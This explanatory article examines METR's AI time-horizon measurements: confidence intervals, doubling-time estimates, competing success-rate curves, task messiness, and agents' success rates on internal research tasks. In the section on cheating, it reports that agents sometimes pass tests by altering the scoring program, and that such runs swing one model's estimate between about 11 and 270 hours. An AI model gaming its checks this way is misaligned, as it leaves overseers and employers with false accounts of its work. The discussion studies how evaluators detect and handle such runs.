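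The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures before the correction come mainly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most of those after it come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | Original tasks | TH1.1 before the March correction | TH1.1 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 min | 4 min |
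| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 60 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 h (5 h to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

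METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR changed the tasks. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals about two and a half months of progress.

The confidence intervals are wider still. METR calculates them by bootstrapping: it draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the top of the interval is eleven times the bottom, and the METR author admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that suits one model tends to suit the others too, but a lead of 10% or 20% still means very little.

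The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. The original collection had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and the best models' horizons passed through most of that range during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. The fitted curve could not match both results closely, and METR estimated the model's horizon at 59 minutes even though it completed most tasks somewhat longer than that.

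A model that completes most of the longest tasks causes a bigger problem, because METR then has to extend the curve beyond its data. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that completes 80% of 16-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of 79 hours, while one that completes 90% would have a horizon of about 200 hours. If there were only ten 16-hour tasks, one extra success could account for the whole difference. METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the TH1.1 tasks, so "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit.

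### How cheating changes the estimate

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by changing the program that scores their work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

How METR treats runs in which the model cheated makes little difference to the general picture for most models. But its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated those runs. That 25-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper figure is also an extrapolation, since it is about 17 times the longest horizon METR considers measurable with these tasks.

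Neither figure is clearly right. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may just have found an easier way to get the points. Leaving these runs out could also skew the result, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining runs would then be too easy. METR did not consider its June figures robust.

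The lower figure, 11 hours, is the safer guide for an employer deciding whether to give GPT-5.6 Sol a job, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work. But it may underestimate how much the model could do without cheating.

### How fast horizons double

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the later results, points out that this faster estimate rested on only six data points. Estimates that focus on recent models still give doubling times of roughly three to four months.

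| Models in the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, on TH1.1 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, on TH1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, on TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first three estimates date from January 2026, before METR corrected its regularisation mistake. Lowering the newest horizons by 20% would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about five days. The choice of tasks matters more, since the original tasks give a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89 for models released since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the tasks.

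Even so, we know the general rate of growth much better than we know any single horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled seven and a half times, or once every 4.7 months. Using the ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5 hours and 66 hours, gives doubling times of 5.6 and 3.5 months. A 13-fold uncertainty in the newest model's horizon changes the doubling time by a factor of only 1.6, because horizons grew so much over the period. Over a shorter period, the same uncertainty would change the doubling time far more. For this reason, Lee argues that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

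The choice of curve also affects the horizons more than the trend. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an analysis by Alexander Barry, who found that METR's curve predicted results left out of the fit at least as well as the alternatives did. But other reasonable curves gave substantially different horizons. If a different curve moves every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. (Knowing the past doubling time doesn't settle what comes next. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four growth models fit the past equally well but make very different predictions.)

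Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR bases its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. Most of its testers attended leading universities and had about five years' experience, and the METR author thinks that top engineers at AI companies would be faster. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths. This probably makes some estimates too short, since a task that someone abandons after ten hours may take more than ten. But if every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would be 30% too long as well, and the doubling time would not change.

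Mistakes that grow with task length are more serious. The METR author cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who is concerned that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR systematically overestimates how long these tasks take people, newer models' horizons will be too high while older models' will be about right, and growth will look faster than it is.

Results from other tests make it less likely that the speed-up comes only from METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but from very different starting points. For example, horizons on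 tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, keeps a separate series for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported progress faster than the trend since 2024. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. The cyber results are useful evidence of rapid growth in that field because they come from a different organisation with its own tasks. They are weak evidence about work in other fields, because developers have trained their models heavily on programming and security.

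### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

By the middle of 2026, the tasks in TH1.1 were too easy to measure the best models well. METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a second set of tasks, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, although models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

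The update reportedly gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between TH1.1's estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, and about half the original seven months. The estimate stayed within TH1.1's range even with longer tasks. If the recent speed-up had come only from models reaching the top of the old test, where METR had to extend the curve beyond its data, we would expect longer tasks to remove much of it.

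Longer tasks help because they let METR see where a model begins to fail. In the earlier example, an agent that completed 80% of 16-hour tasks might have had a horizon of 79 hours, and one that completed 90% might have had a horizon of 200 hours. If testers gave both agents 100-hour tasks, they would expect the first to complete about 45% and the second about 65%, and they could check this directly.

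But long tasks are also expensive to time. If three people each spend 200 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 600 hours of skilled work to get one human completion time, and some of those people may fail. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human completion time becomes harder to measure as tasks lengthen, and proposes also tracking the combined cost of the human and AI work needed for a task. Until someone develops a good alternative, the longest horizons will depend heavily on estimates.

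If METR overestimates how long the longest tasks take, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose the measured horizon grows from one hour to 64 hours in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the horizon has grown only to 32 hours, and the doubling time is 4.8 months. For a true doubling time of seven months to look like 3.6 months over two years, METR would have to overestimate the longest tasks about nine times as much as the shortest ones. An error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily make a doubling time of 4.5 months look like 3.6.

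Changing the kind of task can also change the measured horizon. If the longer tasks are more open-ended, an agent may fail them because they require judgment, even if it could complete a programming task of the same length. Its horizon would then be shorter than on a set of only programming tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR moved to TH1.1, so horizons on TH1.1 and TH2 shouldn't be treated as one trend unless the same models have been run on both.

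### From doubling horizons to halving errors

Ord's model assumes that an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work. This hazard rate is ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by the 50% horizon, so it halves each time the horizon doubles.

On this model, GPT-4, with its four-minute horizon, makes one fatal error for about every six minutes of human work, while Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, makes one for about every 17 hours. The error rate fell 180-fold in 35 months. Developers would cut the error rate by about 70% a year if horizons doubled every seven months, and by 90% if they doubled every 3.6 months.

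This translation fits what METR observed about agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post accompanying the original study, says that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

But repeated attempts at the same tasks suggest that random errors are only part of the explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of failing each of these tasks, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

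The division is probably less sharp than it looks, since an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would still succeed in all six attempts more than half the time. But some of these tasks were clearly much harder for GPT-5 than others of similar length. Some of the improvement may come from gaining a missing skill, so each doubling of the task horizon corresponds only loosely to a halving of the average error rate.

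## How success falls with task length

A 50% horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. To predict how an agent with a two-hour horizon will do on a ten-minute or two-day task, we need the rest of the curve, and its shape may also help explain why agents fail. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer. Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fitted this pattern, but he changed his mind in February 2026.

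### Ord's half-life model

*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* models the probability that an agent completes a task of length t as S = 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

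The horizon h is like a radioactive half-life, but measured in human working time instead of clock time. Like an atom's chance of decaying, an agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of work does not depend on how much it has already done. If h is two hours, an agent that has completed the first six hours of a long task still has a 50% chance of completing the next two. Ord thought this would be a surprising property for a system that reasons. He also took the good fit as a sign that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

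The model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that across all AI models, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

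METR's regularisation mistake probably explains some of this gap, since it made every curve slightly too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36.

Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. His curves fitted some agents better than METR's did and others worse, and he judged the two sets about equal overall. He did not formally test which fitted better, but said that someone should.

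People did not fit the constant hazard rate model as well. On METR's chart, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The model would put their success rate at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### The Weibull refit and Ord's retraction

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton published a more formal analysis on his blog. He used a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers often use to study how long machines and patients survive:

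S = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car that is wearing out. If k is below 1, it falls. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the work already done doubles.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. It showed no clear trend as models improved over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower throughout the task, not because it fell faster.

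In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a special case with one.

At the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person and an agent both have a two-hour 50% horizon, with k at 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. The person completes 22% of 16-hour tasks and the agent completes 9%. On five-minute tasks, the person's success rate is 81% and the agent's is 90%.

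Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low k, like that of humans, would have explained this, but Hamilton's estimate of the model's k was similar to those for other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any one model to say much about its k.

### METR's logistic curve and its rivals

We can write METR's logistic formula more compactly as:

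P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b is the slope β divided by ln 2. With the average slope on METR's original tasks, b is about 0.87. The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b).

The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
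| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are close together over most of this range, so telling them apart would take a lot of data. According to Ord, Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better.

METR (2026) ran a broader comparison in March, testing its usual curve against eleven alternatives, including the Weibull. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curves to the model's other results, and checked how well they predicted the missing ones. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. The Weibull curve, METR's usual curve and several others did about as well as one another.

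With a common slope, a newer model has the same curve as an older one, shifted toward longer tasks, so the 80% and 50% horizons grow at the same rate. The common slope agrees with Hamilton's finding that k didn't change as models improved.

The choice of slope matters most for the best models. With its own slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With the common slope, its 50% horizon falls to a little over eight hours and its 80% horizon rises to about 96 minutes.

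A few failures on very easy tasks can distort the slope fitted to a single model. To show this, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This could only improve its record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

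### Easy and hard tasks produce the same curve

A falling hazard rate does not necessarily mean that agents get better as they work, whether by learning about the task or by correcting early mistakes. Each point on METR's curve comes from a different set of tasks, not from a later stage of the same tasks. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the curve flattens even when the hazard rate within each task is constant.

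Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of ten hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant-hazard prediction from the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
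| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |
| 16 hours | 33% | practically zero | 16% | 0.5% |

The agent's hazard rate stays constant during each task, but it seems to fall in the combined results because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. From those results alone, an analyst would calculate that the agent has a 28% chance of failing in the first hour, a 22% chance in the second if it survives the first, and a 7% chance in the ninth if it survives the first eight. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results would have a k of about 0.63, close to the value that Ord thought typical of AI agents.

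Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also pointed out that METR's curve for people combines individuals of different ability, which flattens it in the same way. Each AI model has its own curve, so this second effect does not apply to the models. Part of the gap between 0.37 for people and 0.6 for models may therefore come from differences between people rather than from people recovering better from mistakes.

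Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect. If METR lists a half-hour task as a two-hour one, agents will do better on it than on a true two-hour task. METR estimates that 80% of people's individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses for other tasks are within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% on METR's usual curve. It would also raise the 80% horizon slightly, making the curve steeper.

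Researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but less than one minute for randomly chosen ones. A statistician who works with METR also calculated 80% horizons for randomly chosen tasks, but his figures for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspects the results differ because he separately handled tasks without measured human times.

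### Using repeated runs to look inside a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. It could even come from tasks whose hazard rate rises as the agent works. So even if METR measured such a curve precisely, the curve could not show that the hazard rate falls within a task.

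Running the same task twice gives more information. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same type. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a randomly chosen one-hour task both succeed is 56%, the same as the success rate for single runs of two-hour tasks.

If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The chance that two separate one-hour runs both succeed is then equal to the success rate of a single task longer than two hours. If the hazard rate rises, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

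Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. None of the main analyses clearly showed the pattern that a falling hazard rate would produce, and the results for models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes suggested the opposite. The chance that two runs both succeeded typically matched the success rate of single runs on tasks only about 1.3 times as long for METR's original tasks, and about 1.4 times as long for TH1.1.

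This may mean that mistakes compound as a task goes on, but missing skills would produce the same result. If an agent always completed some tasks and never completed others, two runs on the same task would both succeed as often as a single run would. METR's results partly fit this pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. The expected figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

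The result is also less secure on the newer tasks. Nine of the ten leading models clearly fell short of a doubling on TH1.1, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If long tasks tend to be harder per hour, for instance because they need rarer skills, the hazard rate would seem to rise within tasks even if it didn't.

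Zhao concludes that the right explanation cannot be determined from METR's data. Researchers would have to run the same task several times at each of several lengths, perhaps by stopping it after one, two and four hours of human work. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues is close to this design, and it found that the hazard rate rose in models that answered without thinking.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

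METR's formula also assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between difficulty and length from the results of 26 models on the 228 TH1.1 tasks. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about two and 30 minutes.

Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of 30-minute tasks. On a nearly flat stretch of the curve, its success rate would instead be almost the same at both lengths.

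A model therefore needs only a small improvement to cross this range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

The new curves predicted left-out results better than the common-slope curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly changes their estimated horizons. But the curves could flatten again beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks in TH1.1. A modest improvement in the models could then lengthen horizons from days to weeks.

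Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how much models have improved on its tasks than of the exact length of task they can complete.

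The link between length and difficulty seems weaker in some other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on using a computer. Of the tasks that took a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that took less than 30 minutes. Many of these short tasks are hard because the agent has to read the screen and respond to it, which people do easily.

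### How uncertain 99% horizons are

The curves differ most at very high success rates. For the agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 104 seconds with a constant hazard rate, 36 seconds on the logistic curve and six seconds on the Weibull curve. The gap between the logistic and Weibull curves is wider when both are fitted to METR's results, and Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is then a twentieth as long as the logistic one.

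Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data do not favour it. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires that level of reliability. An employer who needs an agent to be right 99 times out of 100 therefore can't use its 50% horizon to decide which tasks to give it.

Occasional slips on trivial tasks shorten the 99% horizon further. One of the curves in METR's comparison caps the success rate at 99.5%, however short the task, and it predicted the held-out results about as well as METR's usual curve. For the agent above, this cap alone would cut the logistic 99% horizon from 36 seconds to 16.

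Only much more testing could resolve this. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings in length. If each doubling needed the 300 diverse tasks that METR's Thomas Kwa recommends for a 99% horizon, the whole range would need roughly 5,000. Kwa adds that the tasks would also have to be realistic, because otherwise the test might leave out the kind of task that the agent would fail in actual use.

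## From clean test tasks to messy work

METR measures time horizons on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check of success, but much ordinary work has neither. A messy task may also involve hidden context, other people or scarce resources, and an agent may do much worse on it than on a test task of the same length.

Shorter horizons on messy work would have very different consequences from slower-growing ones. If horizons on messy work are always the same fraction of test horizons, they follow the same trend but reach any given length later. The table shows the delay.

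| Horizon on messy work | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times shorter | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 times shorter | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 100 times shorter | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

If horizons on messy work also grow more slowly than those on test tasks, the gap between them keeps widening. Suppose test horizons start out ten times as long and double every four months, while messy-work horizons double every eight. After two years, test horizons would have grown 64-fold and messy-work horizons eightfold, so the gap would be 80-fold.

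### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones, a list Witkin quotes in his criticism of METR. Software scores every task. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks limit the agent's resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

The lack of punishment for errors in test tasks matters because real work contains more errors that an agent can't undo. An agent that could repair only half of its errors instead of 90% would have a horizon one-fifth as long, even if it made errors at the same rate.

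To measure such differences, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or longer by how many applied to it. They then compared the messier half of the tasks with the cleaner half. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure no longer shows what the best agents can do. The comparison also mixes the effects of messiness and length if the messier tasks take longer. If messiness alone had reduced success on tasks of a given length from 50% to 30%, the horizon on messy tasks would be about 2.7 times shorter, using METR's average slope. Agents would then reach a given horizon on messy tasks roughly five months later than on clean ones, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

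Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had improved at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This is some evidence that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. However, even the messier half was fairly clean. No task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas Kwa's team thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The trend might not hold for work that messy.

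### Witkin's other criticisms, and METR's replies

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of METR's 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and 11 of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions. A model that has memorised a solution will look more capable than it would on new work of the same length. Memorisation would also make capability appear to grow faster, but only if newer models had memorised more than older ones.

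Witkin's objection to how METR paid its human testers seems weaker. He argues that they had a reason to work slowly because they earned $50 to $100 an hour. But they also earned bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. By Witkin's own description of the rules, a tester on $75 an hour who was the fastest to succeed at a task that takes people two hours on average would receive an extra $150 for speed. Stretching the work by an hour would earn that tester another $75 but could lose them the $150 bonus.

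Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. METR accepts much of the criticism but not the conclusion. Thomas Kwa has written that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some of them need high reliability or are hard to check. In its 2025 comparison of different fields, METR said it expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them. METR did not know how big the gap between benchmarks and real work was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR listed the link between benchmark success and real-world effects as something it was still studying.

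Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because the trend holds on both the cleaner and the messier tasks, so it is evidence about more than one narrow kind of test. But METR is uncertain about the growth rate, which seriously limits how well its trend can forecast when agents will do a particular job.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's comparison covered nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons in competition mathematics, science questions and competitive programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own software tasks, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. If horizons double every four months, a two-year lag amounts to a 64-fold gap.

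We would expect this if a field's difficulty lowered the horizon without changing how fast it grows. Poor clicking may also explain much of the computer-use results. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks. An agent that clicks in the wrong place 5% of the time will fail most tasks that need twenty clicks, however well it plans. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

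Self-driving was the exception. Tesla's software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, closing a 40-fold gap would take about nine years instead of 19 months. The self-driving series was also the only one of METR's to come from real use rather than a benchmark, so growth may be slower on real work in general. But a single series about driving is weak evidence for this. Desk work does not require split-second reactions, and an agent that makes a mistake in a document usually has time to fix it.

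In some fields, a time horizon means very little. Models answer questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video does not add steps to the question. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to the price of the job. METR advises reporting plain success rates in such cases.

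The fields METR studied also leave out most of the economy. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks test hardly any of the skills these jobs need. METR warns that researchers choose benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is in other fields.

### Passing the tests and getting the work accepted

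Even in software, code can pass its tests and still need more work before it can be used. In August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the passing code it reviewed was good enough to add to the project without further work. Typical faults included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

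METR followed this up in March 2026 by asking maintainers of open-source projects to review code that newer agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests.

If maintainers rejected half of the passing code at every task length, an agent that passed every test would have only half of its work accepted, so it would have no 80% horizon for accepted work. Maintainers would probably reject a smaller share of very small changes, though. Many of the faults are also easy to fix, so rejected work may still save its user most of the time the job would have taken. Regular faults, such as forgetting the documentation, can be handled with a reminder, but random mistakes require someone to check everything.

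### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have recently begun to publish how well agents do on tasks from their own staff. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

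OpenAI's update of 18 November, *Research acceleration*, reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows include both broad categories and specific tasks.

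| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Writing inference code has the lowest rate in the table, even though it is programming, which developers have trained their models on most heavily. Doing well on programming tests therefore does not guarantee success in a large existing system. But the table does not adjust for task length, so part of the gap between 79% and 25% may exist because monitoring a run takes less time than writing inference code.

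OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more suitable tasks, the success rate will rise faster than the agents' ability. Researchers may also trust the agents more and give them harder tasks of the same length, in which case the success rate will rise more slowly than ability.

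We can convert OpenAI's rates into rough time horizons by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale, and drawing METR's logistic curve through both points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. They differ only because the curve was flatter in October, since success had risen proportionally more on the longer tasks. With METR's average slope for both months, every horizon doubles in about 3.3 to 4 months. Two success rates per month are too few to tell which slopes are right, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the two-hour tasks at the short end of the data. So OpenAI's main figures are compatible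 both with growth as fast as on METR's tests and with growth several times slower.

### Naam's case against the graphs

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes the strongest case that the task lengths agents manage on tests are misleading. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the chart covers only one period. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what that company's data gave, to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

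He compares these figures with the benchmark trend's predictions. For the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. Extending this rule to the newest models gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's, 33 times as long as its figure, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times as long. He also says that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

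The predicted horizons are extrapolations. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. If the index overstated a model's ability by five points, the predicted horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

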